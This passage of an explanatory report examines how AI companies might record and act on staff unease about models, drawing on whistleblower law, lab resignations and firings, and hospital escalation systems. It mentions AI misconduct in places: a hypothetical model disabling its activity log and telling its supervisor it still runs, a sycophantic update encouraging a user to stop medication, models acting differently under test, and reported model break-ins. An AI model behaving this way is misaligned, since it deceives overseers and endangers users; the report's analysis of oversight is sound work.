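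Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA were poor evidence because a chatbot trained on human writing would probably say it had feelings whether or not it did. Lemoine also asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear, in which case it could have been doing the same with him.

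Most researchers rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, but nobody can check it as they could a warning about an O-ring, because there is no accepted test for sentience in a machine. The episode also showed that LaMDA could convince an experienced tester that it was a person. That was worth investigating as a risk to users, even for a company certain that the model felt nothing.

These cases are no more representative than the accidents. Both cases became famous partly because the alarm seemed excessive. A worry that a company checked and dismissed in an afternoon would not have made the news.

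### Records that would give a hit rate

A log of staff hunches gives an accurate hit rate only if it covers every launch or release, including those nobody worried about, and the organisation looks equally hard for faults in all of them.

Each entry should state as specifically as possible what the person thinks is wrong, and the organisation should decide in advance what would count as a match. Otherwise Pierson's email could count as a hit or a miss depending on who judged it. Cases where a warning led someone to change or delay the product should go in a separate category.

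Even perfect records could not have shown how well NASA's engineers predicted disasters, because only two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in one. But O-rings were damaged on seven of the 23 flights in the 1989 analysis, so NASA could have asked its engineers before each flight whether they expected damage, then checked when the boosters came back. AI companies could do the same with the small faults that turn up within weeks of most releases.

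## What whistleblower law requires a worried employee to believe

A log of staff hunches leaves out any that people were afraid to mention. Whistleblower laws try to reduce that fear by forbidding employers to punish staff who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Most of these laws require the employee to have a reasonable belief that the problem exists, rather than proof. This means that the employee sincerely holds the belief and that a person in their position could reasonably hold it.

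### A sincere belief and a reasonable one

American judges have worked out the details mostly in cases about company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron, bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud or a breach of securities rules. The usual starting point is *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), a ruling by the US Labor Department's appeal panel, the Administrative Review Board. The employee must actually have believed that the company was breaking one of the laws the act lists, and a reasonable person with the same facts, training and experience would have to believe it too.

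The employee can be wrong, since courts have regularly held that a whistleblower need not show that anyone actually broke the law, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Some earlier rulings had required a complaint to "definitively and specifically" match one of the listed offences. According to Justia's *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected that stricter test in the case of an employee who had accused Oracle of falsely projecting its sales revenue.

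The reference to training could help a tester whose unease comes from long experience. Someone who has read thousands of replies may be alarmed by three odd ones that would mean nothing to a judge, and the standard is how a reasonable person with the tester's background would react. The tester would still have to show in court that such a person would be alarmed, perhaps by asking colleagues to testify that the replies would have alarmed them too.

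A suspicion without supporting facts usually isn't enough for whistleblower protection, even if something real prompted it. FindLaw's *Ronnie v. Office Depot, LLC* reproduces a 2023 appeal by Christian Ronnie, a financial analyst who measured how many customers moved to another Office Depot when their local store closed. In February 2016, Ronnie found that the company was using two sets of sales figures where it should have used one. His supervisors agreed in writing that the difference was significant and told him to find the cause before anyone changed the calculation. He couldn't find it, and they fired him less than two months after his report.

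Ronnie believed that the company was manipulating the figures and had given him the investigation to stall. The court found nothing to support either belief. Ronnie had not shown that anyone meant to deceive investors or that the error was big enough to matter to them, and he had testified that he was not calling it intentional. "Mere speculation or suspicion" was not enough, so he lost without the court deciding why Office Depot had fired him. The result seems harsh, because his managers had asked him to explain an anomaly and then dismissed him for failing to explain it. A tester who reports odd behaviour but can't say what causes it could easily end up in the same position.

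Appeals courts also differ over how much an employee has to show. According to the Ronnie court, some require at least a sign of intent, importance, reliance or financial loss, while others are more lenient. In one case the Fourth Circuit threw out the Labor Department's orders and told it to dismiss an employee's complaint against Northrop, a defence company. Someone deciding whether to speak up can't be sure whether a court will find that they have shown enough. The employee must also prove that the employer knew or suspected they had made a report, that it punished them, and that the report contributed to the punishment.

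Sarbanes-Oxley covers fraud, so it doesn't protect someone who simply thinks a model is dangerous. It may become more relevant as AI companies go public. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. An employee who reasonably believed that such a disclosure was misleading might then have a claim.

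### California's law on frontier AI

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but the law does not list journalists or the public.

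The law sets a high threshold for catastrophe. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
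- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The employee doesn't have to believe that a catastrophe is likely. A tester who puts the chance at 5% thinks the model is probably harmless, but could still reasonably call the risk material. The threshold is harder to meet when the harm is spread out. If a model encouraged hundreds of unstable users to stop taking their medication, the resulting deaths would stem from separate conversations and wouldn't occur in any of the three ways. OpenAI's testers could have described the April 2025 fault accurately and still not have qualified under this part of the law.

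LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, lists other gaps. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That phrase could cover a large share of a company's staff or just a few people on its safety team, and courts may have to decide. The law also excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

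Every employee is protected when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 itself. For example, SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An engineer who knows that a published risk report left out inconvenient results may have a clearer case than a colleague who senses a hidden danger.

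The law also requires large developers to let covered employees report internally and anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

Good faith is enough to use this anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. As LawAI points out, someone could use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. That person is likely to have a sincere worry and few facts. Even when retaliation is clearly illegal, the state can fine a company only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, because the employee can win damages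 and a court order, and part of the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

### Europe, other states and the federal proposal

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. Its preamble extends this to people with reasonable suspicions but no positive evidence, and excludes unsubstantiated rumours. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, so a danger alone is not enough to qualify a report for this protection. But developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may well be a breach. The directive also covers contractors and, unlike SB 53, relatives who could suffer retaliation.

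New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly regulate what AI developers must publish, report and, in Illinois, submit to auditors. A worried employee in either state would probably do better to rely on general employment law. New York's general whistleblower law covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, it also protects contractors and covers serious harm to even one person. Illinois's general law, as amended from 2025, covers similar dangers and requires only a good-faith belief. That standard is easier to meet for someone who is sincere but can't yet show that the belief is reasonable, though they still have to name a danger.

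There was still no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the proposals in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and BillTrack50 records no action on it after its referral to a committee the same day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the original bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

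The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Congress bill, would protect current staff, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Because it refers to a failure to respond, an employer could argue that a tester who reported a danger on the day they found it had no failure to report. Someone who won a case would get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could force them into private arbitration.

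### One tester and three versions of a warning

Suppose a tester whose job is to assess dangerous behaviour tells a manager only that "this model feels wrong". These laws probably wouldn't protect the tester, because the tester hasn't said who is in danger or from what. A court would have no facts from which to decide whether a reasonable tester would share the concern.

A week later the tester adds three transcripts from ordinary internal use. In each, the model switched off its activity log and then told the person supervising it that the log was still running. Colleagues can now check the claim. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The transcripts show the deception but arguably not the increase in catastrophic risk. Like Ronnie,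 the tester has found something real but hasn't yet connected it to anything the law lists.

Then the tester explains how the behaviour could cause harm. The company plans to let this model work unattended for hours on several hospitals' computer systems. With its log off, the model could damage all of those systems before anyone noticed, and more than 50 patients could die. The tester has described a specific danger, how it could happen, and evidence that the model already takes the first step.

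| Law | "This model feels wrong" | With three transcripts | With an explanation of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | No | Only if the company seems to have misled investors |
| California's SB 53 | No | Doubtful | Probably, for a covered employee |
| EU directive and AI Act | No | Possibly | Probably, if it suggests a breach of the Act |
| New York's general law | No | Possibly | Probably |
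| Proposed federal act | No | Doubtful | Probably, if the company hasn't dealt with the danger |

These are predictions, and the one in the middle column is the least certain. The tester was just as sincere and the model just as dangerous in the first week as in the last. The law protects employees only after somebody has turned the feeling into a claim, but a nervous employee most needs protection before then. A company can fill this gap with a rule that nobody will suffer for raising a sincere concern, however vague, though an employee may find such a promise hard to enforce.

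### What happened to people who spoke up

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

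The letter was about the freedom to warn and did not identify a fault in a particular model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a sympathetic but impatient column, said the harms of language models over the previous year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was fair in 2024 but would be much harder to say after the break-ins of 2026.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately answered Huamani's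 request for comment, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

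*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Coxon may have helped bring this about, but the companies were also disclosing new break-ins by their models at the time.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October. The company told CBS News that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

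A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and say they followed the company's norms as they then stood. According to the letter, the rules for the investigation were still being written while Korbak was working with METR. Balesni was negotiating with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors, and says senior people at OpenAI knew and supported this. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked IT to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

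Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI told Korbak in person, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three without giving details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

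Outsiders can't tell from the published facts whether OpenAI punished inconvenient people or enforced a confidentiality rule it had explained badly. The researchers' account is detailed and OpenAI's is not, but an employer may have legal reasons for saying little about former staff.

Even if the researchers are right, the law might not help them much. SB 53 doesn't list an outside evaluator such as METR among the people an employee can tell. Balesni's discussions with executives come closer to being covered, if he told them about a specific danger and didn't only argue for a policy. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who see them as punishment will be more careful about what they say. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January, when OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination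 against a male colleague, which she denies.

### How much a costly warning is worth as evidence

A person who gives up money or a career to warn the public is probably sincere, because few people would risk $2 million for a belief they didn't hold. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence for the first half of the reasonable belief test, which is that the person sincerely believes what they report.

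Resigning is much weaker evidence that a belief is reasonable than that it is sincere. People can make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and Kahneman and Klein's work gives no reason to think that someone certain enough to resign is more likely to be right. Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google over LaMDA, was almost certainly sincere. A reasonable colleague is persuaded by what the person saw, and Coxon's posts were mostly a forecast and a judgement about how two companies behave. The posts should probably raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the companies are taking large risks, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular model is fit for release.

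The size of the company matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that even at a careful company, one employee in a thousand would resign in public protest each year. A company with 3,000 staff would have a 95% chance of at least one such resignation a year, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from a single one. Several in a short time would be more informative, if the people were worried about the same thing and had not persuaded each other. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, but the reasons varied.

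People who resign may also give up less than it seems. They may keep the shares they have already earned, find another job quickly and gain a large audience. Sceptics add that AI companies benefit when people describe their products as frighteningly powerful, although Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". The three OpenAI researchers did not choose to lose their jobs, so their dismissal doesn't show how strongly they believed their warnings. They also had less left to lose by the time they published their letter.

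Less risky statements can sometimes be more useful. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Signing alongside so many colleagues was much less risky than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction. But together the signatures show that at least 1,300 employees shared the concern, which a single resignation can't show.

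## Deciding what a concern should trigger

Whistleblower law can stop a company from punishing a worried employee, but it doesn't specify how the company should respond to the worry. Many hospitals have a rule that a nurse who is worried about a patient can summon an emergency team without giving any other reason. Researchers have run large trials to test whether such systems save lives. The Mayo Clinic study found that nurses' worry predicts deterioration, but acting on it may still not help, because the team may arrive too late or treat patients who would have recovered anyway.

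### Emergency teams and the "worried" criterion

A medical emergency team is a small group with intensive care skills that comes to an ordinary ward when a patient seems to be getting worse. Ward staff call the team when the patient meets any of several criteria. Most are measurements, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, but the last is that staff are seriously worried, even if all the measurements are acceptable.

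The best-known trial of these teams is MERIT, published in 2005. In this cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. After four months of staff training, they spent six months counting cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

Emergency calls were nearly three times as common in the hospitals with the new teams, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions against 3.1. But the rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 in those hospitals and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients to 1.9 more. The teams could therefore have reduced bad outcomes by two fifths or increased them by a third, so this result is not good evidence that the teams didn't help.

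Worry was also a small part of what MERIT tested. Flabouris, Chen and colleagues (2010) found that it triggered 14.1% of calls in the team hospitals and 0.4% in the others. In the team hospitals, that is roughly one call per 1,000 admissions, too few to change the totals much unless a large share of those calls prevented a bad outcome. Staff there often didn't call at all, and a call came before only 30% of unplanned admissions to intensive care.

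Santiano, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Medical Emergency Team calls comparing subjective to "objective" call criteria*, looked at 3,194 calls from six hospitals over a year. Worry was the most common reason for calling, at 29%. Of the calls made out of worry, 1.1% ended in a cardiac arrest, compared with 7.6% of the calls that met an objective criterion. This could be because worried nurses called earlier, while there was still time to help, or because their patients were less ill.

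Many of these nurses could say what worried them. Low blood oxygen accounted for 27% of the calls made out of worry, and Santiano and colleagues suggested that hospitals might need to refine their criteria for oxygen and breathing problems. A hospital can use its staff's worries this way to find out what it has neglected to measure.

### Martha's Rule

In England, Martha's Rule lets patients and families call for help too. It is named after Martha Mills, who died in hospital after her family repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also get a rapid review from a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

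NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers calls from September 2024 to March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Share that involved acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. So about one in five of all calls changed the treatment of a patient who was getting worse. Many of the remaining calls were also useful, since over a third of those not about deterioration raised a different clinical concern, such as late medication.

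Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026. The score was too low to trigger a review in 1,816 of these cases (81%), but hospitals still transferred the patient in 254 of them and changed the treatment in another 994.

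These numbers are weaker support for listening to people when the scores are reassuring than they look, because they include only calls that reviewers had already decided were about deterioration. They also lack a comparison group. Ward staff might have noticed the same problems a few hours later, and nobody knows how many patients would have done worse without the call. NHS England advises caution in interpreting the figures, though its press release described 524 of the transfers as potentially life-saving (NHS England, 2026).

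The scheme is already expanding, although a national evaluation is still to come. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced one extension in June, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that every emergency department will have the rule by March 2028. Expanding before the evaluation is defensible if a review takes few resources and seldom does harm, but the expansion is not a reason to think the benefit is large.

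Letting anyone call has not overwhelmed hospitals so far. In March 2026 they received 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six per reporting site. However, an anonymous nurse writing in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) says that publicity has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse's hospital had run a similar service for years and typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried that a patient was getting worse. The nurse wants the NHS to provide a separate place for other complaints.

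### Reading worry from nurses' charts

Nurses may hesitate to raise a concern that they can't justify. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how hard it is for them to explain or defend a worry when the patient's vital signs haven't changed. The CONCERN Early Warning System avoids this problem by inferring concern from nurses' behavior. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often, and each check leaves an entry in the electronic record. A machine-learning model turns the timing and frequency of these entries into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

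Researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which may be part of how the system helped.

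This is much better evidence for acting on worry than the Martha's Rule figures. Nurses in the comparison units were presumably just as worried about their patients and checked on them just as often, but their colleagues had no score to alert them. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* raises a question that applies to any early rescue: would the patient ever have needed it? Nobody can answer that for one patient, but researchers can answer it on average with a comparison group.

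There are still reasons for caution. The trial originally reported that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2%, but the researchers published a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figure as about 4%. It still describes the risk of death as lower, but without a figure. The idea that the score measures worry is also an inference, since a nurse may check a patient more often because a doctor asked.

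Other systems that predict deterioration have weaker evidence of benefit. Yin and colleagues pooled trials of predictive systems outside intensive care and found that the odds of death were 1.22 times as high with the systems as without. The plausible range, from 0.61 to 2.31, included both large benefit and large harm. CONCERN was not in this analysis because its units included intensive care. Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction doesn't help if clinicians don't change what they do, if nobody is responsible for responding, or if staff already know the patient is deteriorating.

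Researchers including the two leaders of the CONCERN project later found that nurses' charting patterns also predicted deterioration in data from 208 American hospitals. This supports the system's predictions but doesn't show that using it helps patients. A small follow-up of 54 patients with sepsis comes closer to testing that. Patients whom staff moved to intensive care soon after their score rose were less likely to die, and everyone who waited more than 36 hours died. But staff may have had other reasons for moving some patients late. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for doctors, was enthusiastic but thought hospitals should add intensive care beds before adopting the system.

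### A graded procedure for an AI company

Nobody has run a comparable trial at an AI company, so any procedure for handling developers' unease is a proposal. The closest precedent is the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*, which suggests only responses that take little effort, such as asking for a second opinion. A company could also start with responses like these and move to more demanding ones only when there is a reason.

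The response to a concern should begin by recording it in the words of the person who raised it, with the date, the model version and the conversations that prompted it. "Feels slightly off" is an acceptable entry. If the person can't point to a conversation, someone should ask when they first noticed the feeling and what they had expected the model to do instead. Nobody should reword the entry to fit a standard category, because a vague phrase such as "too keen" may later prove to be the most useful part.

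One objection is alarm fatigue, which sets in when people receive so many false alarms that they stop responding to any. Yin and colleagues list it as one possible reason why continuous monitoring might help less than expected. If a company has ten testers like the one in the earlier invented example, who is uneasy about 10% of sound models, it will get about one false concern for every sound model. The company could manage to read a few transcripts each time, but not to stop every release. It should make concerns easy to record but require more evidence for expensive steps such as stopping a release. It also needs staff with time to follow up on concerns.

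Next, a second person should use the model without knowing that anyone has raised a concern. Managers should sometimes ask for a second opinion when nobody is worried, because otherwise the second person will guess that somebody is. They could also supply the new version and an older one without saying which is which. Agreement between two people who haven't spoken is much stronger evidence than agreement after they have talked. If the second person notices nothing, that is only slightly reassuring. In the invented example, one tester's unease had raised the chance of a serious defect from 2% to 5.8%, and a second tester's lack of unease would lower it only to 4.5%.

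The company should then turn the concern into predictions that could prove false. For example, if someone finds a model too keen to please, testers could predict that it will praise a bad business plan more when the user claims to have written it than when the user says a stranger wrote it. They should write down beforehand how big a difference would count. Suppose such a test catches 80% of models with the defect and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the model passed, the chance that it has the defect would fall from 5.8% to 1.3%. If it failed, the chance would rise to about 49%. Testing is usually much more informative than asking another person for an impression.

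A clean test result clears the model only of the fault being tested for. If the worry was vague, the testers may have misjudged its cause, so they should ask the person who raised it whether the test captures what bothered them. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so evidence from ordinary use matters when the worry is that the model is hiding something.

### Holds, and who can ask for one

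A hold is a temporary stop on a release or training run while someone examines a concern. It makes sense when the possible harm is severe or hard to undo. OpenAI could withdraw an update to ChatGPT in about a day, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. When the possible harm is worse, a smaller chance of a fault is enough to justify delay, so for the worst harms the hold should begin before testing does.

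Every hold should have an end date. By that date, someone has to release the model, change it, or extend the hold and explain why. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that slowing down should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay, according to Axios. An end date is compatible with that as long as nobody treats it as permission to launch. Without an end date, a hold may continue because nobody is working on the problem, and managers will be reluctant to agree to the next hold.

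One person's unease should be enough to hold a release for perhaps two days, just long enough to finish the blind second look and the first tests. A longer hold should require something more, such as a failed test, independent unease from someone else, or a severe harm that the tests can't yet address. If any uneasy tester could stop a release indefinitely, the most anxious person in the building would have a veto. 65% of sound models would make at least one of the ten invented testers uneasy. Even if the company held all of those models for two days, the average delay for a sound release would be only 1.3 days.

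People could also use concerns strategically. An employee might dislike the company's direction, or work on a project that competes with this model for computing power. Callers who use Martha's Rule to complain about waiting times also use a safety channel for something else, though without devious intent. The nurse's remedy would help here, because a company that gives staff another place to argue about strategy will hear less of it in reports about models. The blind second user and the test results also don't depend on the first person's motives, so managers have little need to speculate about them. Managers should also watch for bias on their own side, since one in a hurry can pick a second tester who never finds anything concerning.

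### Written decisions and later scores

One named person should decide how to respond to the concern and be accountable for that decision. That person's bonus and targets should not depend on the launch date. The written decision should state the concern, what the second user and the tests found, why the company is or isn't going ahead, and what evidence would have led to the opposite decision. The person who raised the concern should get a copy, as an employee of a nuclear regulator would after raising one.

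That lets employees, but not outsiders, check the decision. A company won't publish transcripts from an unreleased model, and sometimes it shouldn't. It could instead publish counts, as NHS England does every month for Martha's Rule. For each release, it could report how many people tried the model, how many were uneasy, how many concerns led to a hold, and how many were still unresolved at launch. A company could make these counts look good by discouraging people from raising concerns, so an outside evaluator should be able to read a sample of the records and interview the people who wrote them.

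Some months later, someone who had no part in the decision should compare each original concern with what happened, and should keep cases where the company changed the model separate from the rest.

People may hide their unease once reporting it has consequences. A tester may not want to delay everyone's work, and scoring makes a wrong warning look like a mark against them. The company can reduce this pressure by keeping the scores out of pay and promotion decisions and by collecting everyone's impressions routinely. It should also record a miss when a tester said nothing about a version that turned out to be faulty, so that staying silent is not the safe choice.

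CONCERN looks for signs of worry in nurses' charting, so nurses don't have to declare it. An AI company could similarly look at how often its testers repeat a conversation, open the logs or go back to an older version. Testers who knew about this might change their habits, and some would resent it. The approach is worth trying with volunteers, but no one has shown that developers' behaviour reveals their worries as nurses' charting seems to.

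### During training and internal use

Most of the procedure works before anyone is planning a release, with some changes.

| Step | During a training run | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Record the concern | Note which saved version it is about | Note the task and what access the model had |
| Uninformed second user | Possible once the model can hold a conversation | Choose a colleague who does different work |
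| Predictions and tests | Test older saved versions to find when the behaviour began | Search the existing logs first |
| Hold | Pause the run and keep the saved version | Remove network access or permissions |
| Written decision | Needed before the run restarts | Needed even though there is no launch date |
| Later score | Difficult, because more training may remove the fault | Easier, if the company keeps the logs |

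Holds differ the most between training and internal use. Pausing a large training run leaves expensive chips idle, so unless the worry is about what the model might do during training, a company would probably let the run continue and test saved versions of the model. Internal use can be restricted more selectively. If a developer thinks a model is working around its instructions, the company can cut off the model's internet access and still let employees use it for harmless tasks.

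The written decision may matter more for internal use than for release. Somebody has to approve a release and can ask about outstanding concerns then. Internal use often continues without a similar approval, and people gradually give the model more access. Unless the company sets a date to review a concern, nobody has to decide whether it was justified.

### The April 2025 update, step by step

A written record would have settled some of the dispute over the GPT-4o update. If the testers had written down their complaints and saved the conversations that bothered them, we would know whether they objected to flattery or only to tone. Whether anyone would have written "sycophancy" is speculation, but someone very likely would have if the employees who spoke to the *Times* are right.

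A second user might have noticed the flattery, depending on who it was. Ordinary users preferred the new version in the A/B test, so a randomly chosen colleague might well have liked it too. Someone who knew the Model Spec would have been more likely to notice. It also matters which older version they compared it with. The March version was already too flattering, according to Altman, so the April one might have seemed only slightly worse.

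A targeted test is the step most likely to have caught the fault. Tests for sycophancy existed, and an update that congratulated a user for stopping medication would probably have done badly on one. It is less certain that OpenAI would have chosen that test. If the record had mentioned only tone and style, staff might have checked answer length or the number of exclamation marks, found nothing alarming and launched the update.

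Before the release, nobody would have had a strong case for a long hold, because the update seemed minor and was easy to reverse. OpenAI says it expected the update to be fairly subtle and so didn't announce it. But a hold of a day or two for testing would have been easy to justify, given how many people use ChatGPT. The harm turned out to be worse than it looked, since a rollback doesn't undo what a user in a mental health crisis did in the meantime.

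The written reasons for launching would presumably have been that users liked the update and it did well in tests. A reviewer could then have asked whether users' approval meant much for a model trained on that approval, though we can only guess whether this would have changed the decision. Scoring the testers' concern afterwards would have shown within days that it was right. More usefully, if OpenAI had kept such records for all five GPT-4o updates, it would know how often the testers had felt the same about updates that were fine, and whether they had failed to flag the March one.

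### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both measurements and qualitative signals. It would start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

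OpenAI also said it would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches goes further than most companies' public statements about staff impressions in the examples above, and it directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. But it leaves out almost everything that would make it enforceable. OpenAI didn't say who can block a launch, how many testers must be uneasy, whether anyone must investigate first, or whether a tester who is overruled gets a written answer. A manager could consider the testers' views, launch anyway and still claim to have kept the promise.

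OpenAI has since shown that it will delay models, but in the best-documented case, Astra, the reported reasons were not testers' sense that something was off. They were signs of misalignment and the chance that the model had crossed a written policy's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Altman did write that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", and "felt" leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's later comment that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" could refer to a test score, an impression or both.

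These delays are therefore weak evidence about the 2025 promise. They show that OpenAI can accept a late launch, which keeping the promise requires, but not what it does when the scores are good and the testers are unhappy. If OpenAI had quietly blocked a minor update because testers were unhappy, users would probably never have heard of it, so a lack of public examples would not mean that the company had broken the promise.

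OpenAI is also rewriting its preparedness framework, which contains the critical threshold and dates mostly from 2023. It could use the new version to specify who may stop a launch on a qualitative signal and for how long. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies find it to verify alignment internally. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public, so the pressure to launch on time is unlikely to ease.
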